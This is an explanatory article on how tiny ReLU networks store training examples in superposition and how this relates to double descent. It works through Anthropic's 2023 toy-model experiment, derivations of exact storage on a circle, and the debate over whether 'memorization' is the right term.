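# How small neural networks store training examples in superposition, and the link to double descent

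## The basic ideas of superposition, memorization and double descent

A neural network uses superposition when it represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a very small network on limited data. The network stored the training examples themselves in superposition when there were few of them, and switched to storing properties that new inputs share when there were many. Between these two ranges, its error on new inputs rose. This rise resembles double descent, in which increasing the size of a model or dataset makes predictions worse before making them better.

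### Features, sparsity and superposition

A hidden layer of a neural network represents each input as a list of m numbers, which is a vector in a space of m hidden dimensions. They are called "hidden" because they lie between input and output. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in that space. The stronger the property, the further the vector extends in that direction. A common example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as though one direction represented gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that they have no settled definition of a feature in a real model, but in their synthetic data each feature is one coordinate of the input vector.

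A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other. A network can store more than m features by using directions that are not all at right angles, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is active, the readings for others shift too. How much this matters depends on sparsity, S, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. Many natural features are very sparse. For instance, most words in most texts have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

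Elhage and colleagues studied the trade in what they call the ReLU output model, which squeezes n input features into m hidden dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column gives one feature's direction in the hidden space. The hidden vector h is the compressed form of the input x. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives a value for each feature. The bias b shifts each value by a fixed amount, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between x and the output x'.

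When a model with two hidden dimensions is trained on unlimited data with five features of unequal importance, the number of features it represents depends on their sparsity. When every feature is always active, the model gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

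Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so an active feature raises the readings of its two neighbours by about 0.31 of its own. It makes the readings of the two far corners negative, and ReLU sets those to zero. A negative bias can remove the neighbours' readings as well. If each direction has squared length 1.45 and each bias is −0.45, a single feature at full strength comes back as 1 and the other four come back as 0. At lower strengths the feature is recovered imperfectly (an input of 0.5 returns about 0.28), but the other four still come back as 0.

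The scheme can fail when two features are active at once. If their corners aren't neighbours, their hidden vectors add up to one that points at the corner between them. The model then returns the feature at that corner, which was absent, and neither of the two that were present. Superposition causes little error only if this rarely happens. When each of five independent features is zero half the time, two or more are active in 81% of inputs. This falls to 8% when each is zero 90% of the time, and to about one input in 100,000 at 99.9%.

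Elhage and colleagues make the same point in general form by splitting the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, according to how many features are active at once. As S approaches 1, inputs with one active feature or none dominate. For equally important features, each active alone at full strength, the loss is

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The second is interference, and it vanishes whenever the overlap between two directions plus the bias is zero or less. A linear model has no ReLU, so every overlap costs something, positive or negative, and it never gains by holding more than m features.

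The toy model can't show whether large networks also use superposition, but the idea has been useful in studying them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) assumed superposition and searched one layer of a commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, for feature directions. They found many that people can interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Their largest search allowed for 34 million features, but about 65% of those never activated on a sample of ten million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

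### Overfitting, memorization and double descent

Researchers judge a trained model by its training loss, measured on the examples it was trained on, and its test loss, measured on examples not used in training. A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in the training set that don't recur in new examples, so its training loss is low but its test loss is high. Memorization, a narrower term, means that the model stores enough information about an individual example to reproduce it. A language model does this when it continues a passage word for word from its opening. Memorization isn't always a fault, since someone who asks for a famous speech wants the exact words.

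Textbooks traditionally described test loss as a U-shaped curve, because a model with too few parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) misses real structure in the data and one with too many fits the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that the loss can fall again as the model grows further, and they named the whole shape double descent. In one experiment they classified handwritten digits, using 10,000 training examples and a model that adds up fixed random waves and fits only their coefficients. Test error fell, then climbed to a peak at 10,000 waves, where the classifier had no predictive ability. This peak was at the interpolation threshold, the point where a model first fits its training data exactly. With more waves, the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U.

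Manfred Opper described behaviour similar to double descent in 1995, before it had that name. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) made it a topic in deep learning, finding it in standard image classifiers and translation models. Test error rose to a peak and then fell as the models got larger. It also rose and then fell during the training of a single large model, so training for longer sometimes reversed overfitting.

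Dataset size gave the strangest result. For some translation models, 18,000 training examples produced a worse test loss than 4,000.

Nakkiran and colleagues unify these cases using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. They hypothesize that test error peaks when this number is close to T, the number of training examples. Adding parameters or training for longer raises the effective model complexity. Adding data raises T, so a model whose complexity was well above T can end up close to it.

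They also found that the peaks were strongest when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training data. Without false labels, the peaks often flattened into plateaus, although they survived in some settings. Practitioners seldom see double descent. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that ordinary regularization (any measure that discourages extreme fits) is enough to suppress it, and that studies of how language models improve with scale generally don't show it.

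### Why the test loss peaks

Linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs, shows the usual cause in a simple calculation. Suppose the true rule has two weights, 1 and 0, so that the output always equals the first input. Many pairs of weights exactly fit a single training example with inputs (1, 0) and output 1. The smallest weights that do so are (1, 0), which happen to be correct. A second example has inputs (1, 0.01) and a correct output of 1, but noise makes the recorded output 1.1. There are now as many examples as weights, and the only exact fit is (1, 10). The second input barely varies in the data, so it needs a large weight to account for the error of 0.1. For a new input of (0, 1), the model therefore predicts 10 instead of 0.

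Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, worked out the same effect for d weights and T examples with random inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, started from zero weights picks the smallest exact fit whenever several exist. If σ² is the variance of the noise and ‖β‖² the squared length of the true weights, the expected test error beyond the unavoidable noise is approximately

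(1 − T/d)‖β‖² + σ²T/(d − T) for T below d, and σ²d/(T − d) for T above d.

The first term is the error from directions that the examples don't cover, and it shrinks steadily with more data. The second is amplified noise, and it grows without bound as T approaches d. Nakkiran's case has 1,000 weights, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1. With these values, the formula gives an excess error of 0.51 for 500 examples and 0.19 for 900. At 990 examples the error rises to 1.0, no better than predicting zero every time. Past the threshold it drops quickly, to 0.10 with 1,100 examples. Adding data therefore increases the error between roughly 900 and 1,000 examples, and the simulations agree with the formula.

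The same reasoning applies to the second descent in model size. A model with many more weights than examples can fit them exactly in many ways, some of which use small weights. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting a curve through ten points, first with 40 random features and then with 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, but the larger model's curve was smoother. Its weight vector, suitably scaled, had a length of about 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model.

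The peak in test error can occur without random noise in the data. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) traces the peak in linear regression to three conditions that must occur together: the training inputs vary only slightly in some direction, the test inputs vary a lot in that direction, and the best possible model still makes errors on the training data. Those errors can be random or come from a regular pattern that no setting of the weights can capture. The peak disappears when the true rule is linear and free of noise.

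For deep networks this remains an analogy. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect a similar mechanism, in which effectively only one model fits the data at the threshold and small errors badly degrade it, but they leave the full explanation open. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, still describe double descent as poorly understood in modern deep learning. Their experiments are consistent with the suspected mechanism, since the pronounced peak disappeared when they averaged the predictions of many plausible models instead of training one.

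### Could a network memorize in superposition?

The toy models of 2022 had unlimited data, so they could not overfit, and the work left open what memorization looks like inside a network. Henighan and colleagues start from a language model that can recite text. The most obvious mechanism is a lookup table, in which the network would devote one neuron, a unit that carries a single number, to each memorized passage. The neuron would activate when the opening of its passage appeared and then trigger the continuation.

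This is extremely wasteful. A layer with a thousand neurons could hold only a thousand passages, and each neuron would be inactive on almost all text. A detector for one exact passage is about as sparse as a feature can be, and two of them would never be active at once, because the openings of two different passages can't both be the text immediately before the next word. In the pentagon, a false third feature appeared only when two features were active together, so passage detectors could share neurons with very little interference.

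The argument makes memorization in superposition plausible, but it gives no evidence that any language model works this way. Henighan and colleagues used the toy model to test whether it happens at all when data are limited. They distinguish a data-point feature, which is a direction the network devotes to one training example, from a generalizing feature, which is a direction for a property that many inputs share, including new ones.

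Christopher Olah, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, also cared about the answer because overfitting might have proved too messy for anyone to ever explain. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, had mostly succeeded with clean circuits that generalize, and there were signs that networks that overfit more are harder to understand. For image models, he thought this would be sad but bearable, because larger datasets reduce overfitting. Language models are a harder case because they should memorize some texts, such as the US Constitution and Shakespeare.

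## The experiment of training the toy model on limited data

Henighan and colleagues used the ReLU output model from 2022 but trained each model repeatedly on a fixed set of T examples instead of an unlimited supply of new ones. They varied T from a few to many thousands and looked at how each trained model arranged its two-dimensional hidden space.

### The data and the training procedure

Each input is a list of n = 10,000 features. A feature is zero with probability S = 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so an example has about ten active features. Henighan and colleagues then rescale every example to unit length, so the squares of its values add up to 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error averaged over the T examples, with all features weighted equally.

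The experiment uses m = 2 hidden dimensions so that the hidden vectors are easy to plot. The model isn't expected to reconstruct its inputs well, since two numbers can't preserve 10,000 independent features.

The remaining choices make the examples easy to tell apart. Henighan and colleagues say they picked the task to produce the most extreme version of the effect. They found that a model most clearly treats examples as features when the examples are at right angles to each other and have similar lengths.

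High sparsity makes two random examples likely to be orthogonal. They are orthogonal if they share no active feature, and at these settings they share one only about 1% of the time (10,000 × 0.001²). A single shared feature typically gives a cosine of only about 0.075, an angle of 86 degrees.

The large number of features lets the experiment distinguish storing examples from storing features. In a model with five features that are each zero 90% of the time, four out of five non-empty inputs contain a single active feature, and storing such an example is the same as storing its feature. With 10,000 features at S = 0.999, only about one example in 2,200 has a single active feature.

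Rescaling gives all the examples the same length. Without it, the standard deviation of their squared lengths would be about 42% of the mean. Differences like this average out when each example has enough active features, and Henighan and colleagues would have preferred to rely on that, but they note that it would take "annoyingly large vectors". By a simple calculation, cutting the standard deviation to 5% of the mean would take about 720 active features per example, and keeping the chance of overlap near 1% would then take about 52 million features in total.

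Equal lengths matter because the model uses the same weights to compress an input and to reconstruct it. With orthogonal examples of equal length and unlimited numerical precision, the model can store any number of them on a circle. Separate weights for the two steps would make the rescaling unnecessary, and Henighan and colleagues think this setup is closer to most real networks. But the hidden vectors would then differ in length, making the polygons less perfect.

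Each model trained for 50,000 steps with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. Every step used all T examples (a "full batch") because a given feature appears in only one example per thousand, so a small random sample would give a noisy estimate of how to change the weights. The step size rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 steps and then fell smoothly to zero. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was 0.01.

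The number of training steps, the use of full batches and the falling step size all seemed to matter. Henighan and colleagues suspect that a very small hidden space makes good solutions harder to find, since models with more than three hidden dimensions were much less sensitive to these choices. In some experiments, they trained several models from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss.

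Olah later said that the team had not specifically tuned the task for overfitting or memorization. But Henighan and colleagues write in their statement of contributions that eliciting the behaviour took careful tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile fully. In the result's favour, Olah had predicted the behaviour before Henighan ran the experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that a network can store examples in superposition under suitable conditions, but poor evidence about how often networks do so.

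### Polygons of examples and a pentagon of features

Henighan and colleagues first plotted the columns of W, one point per feature, for models trained with small T. In the 2022 models these points had formed clean polygons, but here they formed complicated scatters. They then plotted the hidden vectors of the training examples and found a regular polygon with one corner for each example.

Both plots describe the same weights. Five examples contain only about 50 of the 10,000 features, so almost all the columns belong to features that never occur in training, and training has little reason to put those in order. The other columns depend on the examples. Let X be the table with one training example per column, and let H be a table of the hidden vectors that would form the polygon. If the examples are exactly orthogonal and have unit length, the weights

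W = HXᵀ

send every example to its corner, because XᵀX is then the identity matrix and WX = H. Under these weights, a feature that occurs in a single example points in that example's direction, and its column is longer the stronger the feature is in that example. A feature that occurs in two examples points somewhere between them. A plot of features would therefore show spokes of uneven length under a lot of clutter, while a plot of examples shows a polygon.

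The directions of the corners are therefore data-point features. Anthropic's abstract describes overfitting in these models as storing examples in superposition. Henighan and colleagues consider extending this to neural networks in general. Under what they call a naive theory, networks memorize and overfit when they operate on data-point features instead of generalizing ones. They expect the theory to be too simple but think it may point to something useful.

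Training didn't always produce a single polygon. Occasionally the examples ended up on two circles of different sizes, with a wide angular gap between the points on one circle and those on the other. Henighan and colleagues regard these cases as optimization failures, in which training did not merge the circles.

When T is large, five features form a pentagon and the model largely ignores the other 9,995. Chance determines which five it represents, since all features are equally common and equally important. The hidden vectors of the examples also trace out a pentagon, because an example rarely contains more than one of the five. At S = 0.999, about 99.5% of examples contain none of them and lie near the centre, about 0.5% contain exactly one and lie towards a corner, and the very few that contain two or more lie elsewhere.

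### Dimensionality as a measure of storage

Plots become hard to read once there are hundreds of points, so Henighan and colleagues also used a number. Elhage and colleagues had defined the dimensionality of a feature as the share of the hidden space that it has to itself:

D(feature i) = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The denominator measures how far each feature, including feature i, extends along that direction, and adds up the squares. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature that shares its direction with many others has a dimensionality near 0. Henighan and colleagues define the dimensionality of an example in the same way, with hidden vectors in place of the columns of W:

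D(example i) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

If five examples are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the numerator of each example's dimensionality is 1. In the denominator, the example itself contributes 1, its two neighbours at 72 degrees contribute about 0.095 each, and the two farther examples at 144 degrees contribute about 0.655 each. These add up to 2.5, so the dimensionality is 1/2.5 = 2/5. For T evenly spaced examples (three or more), the denominator is T/2, so each example gets 2/T, an equal share of the two dimensions. That is 0.2 for ten examples and 0.02 for a hundred.

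The features in the same model have a much lower dimensionality because several of them share each direction. If ten columns of equal length pointed at each of the five corners, and all other columns were negligible, each feature would have a dimensionality of 0.04.

As T increases from a few examples, the measured dimensionality of the examples falls in line with 2/T, while that of the features stays small. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment for Henighan and colleagues, judged that their models stopped following this pattern at about 700 examples. Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, the test loss was higher and neither plot had a clean structure. Henighan and colleagues couldn't explain what these models were doing, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) later attributed much of the confusion to failed optimization. From about 5,000 examples,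 five features have a large dimensionality, while the other features and the examples have small ones.

Even those five features have dimensionalities noticeably below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the 9,995 ignored features, each of which adds a tiny amount to the denominator. If each ignored column were 1% as long as a pentagon column and pointed in a random direction, together they would raise the denominator from 2.5 to 3.0 and cut the dimensionality to 0.33.

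Dimensionality is a ratio, so doubling the length of every vector leaves it unchanged, and it does not show how much the lengths varied. Hidden vectors and feature columns were longest at around T = 30, shrank rapidly in the middle regime, and levelled off once the model represented features. The overall size of the weights and biases changed in the same way.

### Whether "memorization" is the right word

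A commenter on the online forum LessWrong doubted that the models trained on few examples are "more memorizing" than the others. One can describe the training data either as combinations of 10,000 sparse features or using T sparse features, each of which is a whole example and is active only on that example. When T is below 10,000, the second description is simpler and fits the data just as well. The researchers know that they generated the 10,000 features independently, but the network cannot learn this.

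In about nine out of ten toy datasets with T = 5, no feature occurs twice. Such a dataset is like five recipes with ten ingredients each and no ingredient in common. The recipes could come from a kitchen that combines ingredients at random or from one that cooks only five dishes. The recipes are not evidence for the random kitchen over the other, and five dishes is the simpler explanation. If the kitchen does cook only five dishes, a model that has stored the five recipes will reconstruct every future order perfectly.

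A model that stores whole examples uses nothing it learns from one example to help with another. The commenter argued that the description in terms of features has the same limitation when the examples barely overlap, since knowing how much saffron goes into one recipe doesn't help with four recipes that contain none. On this view, calling one solution "generalizing" is a value judgement about which of several hypotheses is better when they all explain the data equally well.

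The commenter also pointed out how the design lets the model use the simpler description. The model compresses and reconstructs with the same weights, so it can switch from features to examples only if the switch is a rotation, which it is when the examples are orthogonal and have unit length.

Olah replied that, in this experiment, the models that represent features get a lower test loss and are the only ones that beat random. This is correct, but the margin must be small. A model that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1, because every example has unit length. Five features out of 10,000 account for an average of 0.05% of the squared length of a new input, so recovering them perfectly would reduce the loss by about 0.0005. Olah also judges the models on new inputs from the researchers' own generator, which the commenter says the network can't have any information about.

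Olah granted much of this. He agreed that treating examples as features is a very reasonable hypothesis for the network when T is below n, and that other ways of generating data could look similar in a small dataset but generalize differently. He thinks the answer then depends on what natural data are like. He expects language to resemble the toy data in having very many, very sparse features, such as particular people, restaurants and street intersections, many of which probably occur less than once in ten million tokens. He also thinks that repeated passages put a model in something like the small-data situation even when the dataset is huge. He said that all of this was intuition.

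Much of the disagreement comes from confusing memorization with overfitting. Whether a model has overfitted depends on the new inputs it will receive. The model that stored five recipes has memorized them in both kitchens, but it has overfitted only in the random kitchen.

Another commenter brought up counterfactual memorization, a definition that also works without knowing the generator. It compares the loss on an example between models trained with and without that example. A toy model trained on four of the five examples would usually have no information about the ten features in the fifth, so the difference should be large. Removing one example out of 20,000 should barely change the pentagon of features. The word "memorization" therefore fits the small-data models. The objection is a bigger problem for the naive theory, which treats memorizing and overfitting as the same thing.

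There are also cases where the simpler description is wrong and researchers can check. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder, which is a network that imitates one layer of a model using units that are rarely active, so that people can read off what the layer computes. The layer in question computed the absolute value of each input and did nothing else. Olah then made one particular input p, with the value 1 in three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that added

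p · ReLU(λp·x − b)

to its output, where λ sets the unit's sensitivity and b its threshold. This unit activates on p and outputs p, so Olah calls it a "datapoint feature". It lets the transcoder handle p more sparsely than the three separate units it would otherwise need, and training rewards sparse activity. But the layer itself has no special treatment of p. Finding a data-point feature with such a tool is therefore not enough to show that the underlying model memorized anything.

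### The duality between examples and features

In his reply on LessWrong, Olah also cited a mathematical duality between examples and features, which he considered a very deep observation about the two descriptions. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) derived this duality for a form of linear regression. In the paper's setup, M underlying properties determine each input and its correct output. The model receives P random mixtures of these properties and uses T examples to learn one coefficient for each mixture.

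Let u be the table of mixing weights, with P rows and M columns, and let x be the table of examples, with M rows and T columns. The model works with the product ux. Both tables contain random numbers, so transposing the product lets the examples play the part of the mixing weights and the mixing weights play the part of the examples. When P and T are both below M, the outputs contain no noise and nothing restrains the size of the coefficients, the average test loss is

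c · Δ(P) / (1 − P/T) for P below T, and c · Δ(T) / (1 − T/P) for P above T.

Here c is a constant and Δ(k) measures how much of the variation in the underlying properties a model misses when it has only k mixtures or only k examples. Swapping P and T leaves the loss unchanged unless the outputs are noisy. Without noise, a model with 100 mixtures and 1,000 examples does as well on average as one with 1,000 mixtures and 100 examples.

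*Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024) fully solves the same model. It also relates the duality to a pattern in larger networks, where loss falls at a similar rate whether parameters or data are added.

The duality makes the commenter's position less strange, since it gives a setting in which too few examples and too few features have exactly the same effect. It doesn't settle the argument about the toy model, because the regression differs from it in three ways. P is the number of mixtures available to the regression, whereas n is the number of features in the data. The mixtures are random and fixed, while the toy model learns its weights. The regression also has no equivalent of the toy model's final ReLU, which acts on each feature's output separately and without which superposition would not be beneficial.

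## How two neurons can store many training examples

With only two hidden neurons, the toy model can in principle store any number of orthogonal, unit-length examples as the corners of a polygon. The derivation below is a reconstruction from the model's equations, not Henighan and colleagues' own. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a similar construction, also using large weights and negative biases, for inputs with a single active feature.

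### Exact storage on a circle

Let Xᵢ stand for training example i. The values in an example are never negative, so two examples are orthogonal only if they share no active features. Every feature that occurs in the training set therefore belongs to exactly one example.

Place T hidden vectors hᵢ at equal distances around a circle of radius r, and let

W = Σᵢ hᵢXᵢᵀ

This is the table W = HXᵀ from the previous section, written as a sum. It sends example k to its corner hₖ. Multiplying by Wᵀ then gives

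WᵀWXₖ = Σᵢ (hᵢ·hₖ) Xᵢ

Before the bias and the ReLU, the output is a mixture of all the stored examples. Example k has a weight of r², its two neighbours on the circle each have a weight of r² cos(2π/T), and examples farther round the circle have lower weights.

The bias has to remove everything except example k. If a feature has the value v in its example, give it a bias of −v · r² cos(2π/T). The features of the two neighbours then land exactly at zero, those of all other examples land below zero, and the ReLU removes them. Example k itself keeps a weight of r²(1 − cos(2π/T)). For exact reconstruction this must equal 1, so

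r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/T)), which is roughly T²/2π² when T is large.

Features that never occur in training can have zero weights and zero bias, so the network outputs 0 for them. For the other features, the bias is −(r² − 1)v. For T = 5, the formula for r² gives 1.45, so the bias is −0.45v. These are the same numbers as in the pentagon of features described earlier.

Geometry explains why the radius must grow. The features of example k switch on only on one side of a straight line in the hidden plane. This line passes through the two neighbouring corners, and corner k lies a distance of 1/r beyond it. As more corners are added to the circle, a smaller fraction of the radius lies beyond each line, so the circle has to expand to keep the output at full strength.

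### What exact storage costs

The examples have unit length and are orthogonal, so the squared norm of W (the sum of its squared entries) is T·r². It grows roughly as T³, so the norm of W grows roughly as T^1.5. The norm of the bias vector is (r² − 1)√T, which grows faster, roughly as T^2.5.

| Examples T | r² | Squared norm of W | Norm of W | Norm of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.45 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
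| 30 | 46 | 1,370 | 37 | 245 |
| 100 | 507 | 50,700 | 225 | 5,060 |
| 700 | 24,800 | 17.4 million | 4,170 | 657,000 |

The derivation sets no maximum for T, whereas a two-neuron network that gave each stored example its own neuron could store only two. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Alternative Models of Superposition*, its author also reports finding no clear limit with orthogonal inputs, saying only that a model should be able to hold "a lot".

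Numerical precision is one limit on how many examples two neurons can store. The model recovers an example as the difference between two large numbers, r² and r² − 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding erases this difference when r² reaches about 17 million, at around 18,000 examples.

Weight decay also limits how many examples two neurons can store. Perfect recall can reduce the training loss by at most 1, since a model that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1. The weights needed for perfect recall keep growing with the number of training examples, T, so for any fixed strength of weight decay, the penalty on large weights must eventually exceed the benefit.

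Optimization probably limits storage much sooner. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the current step size at each update, however steep the loss is. The step sizes in this experiment add up to about 25 over the 50,000 steps, so a parameter can move only about that far from its starting value. A typical active feature has a value of about 0.32 in its example, so exact storage needs a bias of about −14 for 30 examples and about −160 for 100 examples, which is too far to reach. By this rough estimate, exact storage is out of reach from around 40 examples.

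With more neurons, the network can store the same number of examples with a much smaller r². A third hidden dimension lets the corners spread over a sphere, which reduces the r² needed for a hundred examples from 507 to roughly 15. This may partly explain why Henighan and colleagues found larger hidden spaces much less sensitive to the details of training.

### Weight norms in the trained models

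The trained models followed this pattern only at first. Exact storage would have required their hidden vectors to keep growing in proportion to T, but the vectors were longest at around T = 30, close to the limit of exact storage estimated above. This match could be a coincidence. Training with more or larger steps would test it, since the peak should then move to a larger T if the estimate is right.

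Jermyn's replication for Henighan and colleagues showed the same general pattern. In both sets of models, the bias had a smaller norm than the weights for small datasets, a larger norm for somewhat larger datasets, and a smaller norm again once the models represented features. The derivation predicts the first crossing, because the ratio of the two norms under exact storage is r − 1/r, which passes 1 at seven examples.

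Jermyn's largest bias norms were about three times those in the original experiment. His weight norms rose between T = 100 and T = 1,000, while the original ones were closer to a plateau. Exact storage would need a 32-fold increase over that range.

A model can arrange its examples in a regular polygon without storing them exactly. The measured dimensionalities can't rule this out, because they don't depend on the circle's radius. Suppose a model with 100 evenly spaced examples has the radius that 30 examples would need. With the best shared bias, it returns each example at 38% of its proper strength, mixed with its two neighbours at 29% each and faint traces of the next two. Its training loss is 0.55, compared with 0 for perfect recall and 1 for outputting nothing, yet each example still has a dimensionality of exactly 2/100. The models trained on between about 30 and 700 examples may have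 stored blurred versions like these.

The weight norm rises and then falls with dataset size in at least one other network that memorizes. The blog post *How does memorization affect l2?* (2026), written partly by an AI agent, describes a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons trained on random inputs with random labels, so it could fit the data only by memorizing. The weight norm grew most during training at about 3,200 examples, below the network's capacity, which was roughly estimated at 5,000. The post suggests that small datasets are easy to memorize without moving the weights far, and that examples in large datasets pull the weights in conflicting directions. But training lasted only 1,000 steps, so the peak could also reflect how far the weights had time to move.

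### When the points settle on two circles

The condition for exact storage also explains the failures in which the examples ended up on two circles. For any arrangement of the hidden vectors, every other example i must satisfy

hₖ·hᵢ ≤ ‖hₖ‖² − 1

or else the model will return some of example k when it should return only example i. Henighan and colleagues put this in terms of a straight line having to separate each point from the rest, and say that points on the smaller circle therefore need a large angular gap from those on the larger one.

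Suppose the circles have radii 5 and 7. Neighbours can be as little as 12 degrees apart on the larger circle and 16 degrees apart on the smaller one. But a point on the smaller circle must be at least 47 degrees from any point on the larger one, because a longer hidden vector any closer would extend past the smaller-circle point's line. An arrangement with one arc of each circle has two such gaps, which together take up about a quarter of the available angle. A single circle would store the same examples with shorter vectors.

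### Why two neurons hold more examples than features

The same two neurons hold only about five features when data are plentiful. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* attributes this partly to errors when two features are active at once, as in the pentagon. Memorized examples don't cause these errors because the model receives only one example at a time.

Stored examples also have a fixed strength, unlike features in the toy data. When strength varies, a weak reading from the right feature can look like a strong reading from a neighbouring one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* notes that the toy models don't separate mutual exclusivity from fixed strength as explanations, since memorized examples have both properties.

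The storage scheme shows what varying strength would do on its own. If example k arrives at a fraction c of its usual strength, the model multiplies the stored example by

ReLU(1 − r²(1 − c))

With five stored examples, anything above 31% strength produces some output. The threshold rises to 97.8% with 30 examples and 99.8% with 100. A large polygon works only because every example comes back at almost exactly its stored strength.

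Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied the case in which only strength varies, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Each of their inputs has exactly one active feature, with a random value between 0 and 1, so features never interfere by being active together. They looked for critical points, which are arrangements at which a small change to the weights has no first-order effect on the loss. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points. For models with more than eight features, they conjectured that a polygon with one corner per feature is a critical point only if the number of features is a multiple of four.

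Their polygons are also smaller than exact storage requires. The hexagon has vectors of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62, compared with 1.41 and −1 for exact storage. When a feature is at full strength, the hexagon therefore returns it at 1.13 instead of 1, and each neighbour at 0.25 instead of 0. But it responds to weaker inputs than the exact-storage hexagon does. Averaged over all input strengths, its squared error is 0.048, compared with 0.083 for the exact-storage hexagon and 0.333 for a model that returns nothing. A 30-sided polygon built for exact storage would have an error of about 0.32 on such inputs, only slightly better than returning nothing.

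Varying strength is thus enough to make large exact-storage polygons a poor choice for features, even if no two features are ever active together.

### What happens to a new input

A new input almost never resembles a stored example closely enough to produce any output. With five stored examples, about 95% of new inputs contain none of the features that occurred in training. Under the ideal weights, such an input has a hidden vector of zero, and because the biases are zero or negative, every output is also zero.

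In a trained model, the columns for features that never occurred keep roughly their small random starting values. A new input therefore has a hidden vector of length about 0.02. With 30 stored examples, this changes the weight of any stored example by at most about 0.14, while the bias subtracts almost 45.

An input that shares one feature with a stored example also falls far short of the threshold. The cosine between them is typically 0.075, and it replaces c in the formula for partial strength if the input overlaps with no other stored example. The threshold is 0.31 for five examples and 0.978 for thirty. With hundreds of stored examples, a new input overlaps with several, but their corners usually point in different directions, so their contributions don't add up to anything close to the threshold.

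The ideal memorizing model therefore has a test loss of about 1, the same as a model that always outputs zeros. If the test loss rises above 1, the model must have stopped following this scheme.

### When the examples overlap

Examples drawn from the toy data are only approximately orthogonal. About 1% of pairs share a feature, or roughly four of the 435 pairs among 30 examples. With T = 1,000 examples, each one overlaps with about ten others. Henighan and colleagues observe that these overlaps make some random training sets easier to memorize than others.

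A single overlap between two examples can greatly distort the output when r² is large. Suppose example k shares a feature with example j and their cosine is 0.075. Under the ideal weights, the hidden vector of example k is hₖ + 0.075hⱼ instead of hₖ. With 30 examples, this can change the weight of example k in the output by up to 3.4 in either direction, when the correct weight is 1. The model may therefore return the example at several times its correct strength or not at all.

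Training can partly correct for this by adjusting W so that each example still reaches its proper corner. But the shared feature also has to be active for both examples and inactive for all the others. The model can activate a feature only on one side of a straight line, and a line across a polygon separates a run of neighboring corners from the rest. Exact storage is therefore possible only if the two examples are at adjacent corners.

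Each corner has only two neighbours, so an example that shares different features with three others generally can't be next to all of them. This problem is rare with 30 examples, but with 100 it affects about eight of them. With 1,000 it affects nearly all of them. Exact storage on a circle then becomes impossible, even with perfect precision and no weight decay. A model can still put examples that share features close together, and Anthropic's 2023 reanalysis describes clusters of correlated examples in the middle regime.

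## The rise in test loss between the two regimes

A model that stores its training examples exactly has a loss of about 1 on new inputs, and a model that represents five features has a loss slightly below 1. Henighan and colleagues found models between these two regimes that did worse than either. At each dataset size they trained four models, each on a different random training set, because some sets are easy to memorize and others favour learning features. The average test loss had a clear bump between the regimes, so more data made the models worse over part of the range.

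Averaging different kinds of model can't explain the bump. If the four models at one dataset size were a mix of memorizing and feature models, their average loss would be about 1 at most. The measured average is higher, so some of them must have done worse than a model that outputs nothing.

### The size of the rise

The bump is small in the original experiment. The test loss reaches about 1.01, so at the worst dataset sizes the trained models were about 1% worse than a model that always outputs zeros, which has a loss of 1.

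The benefit of learning features is smaller still. Recovering five features perfectly lowers the loss by about 0.0005, a twentieth of the height of the bump.

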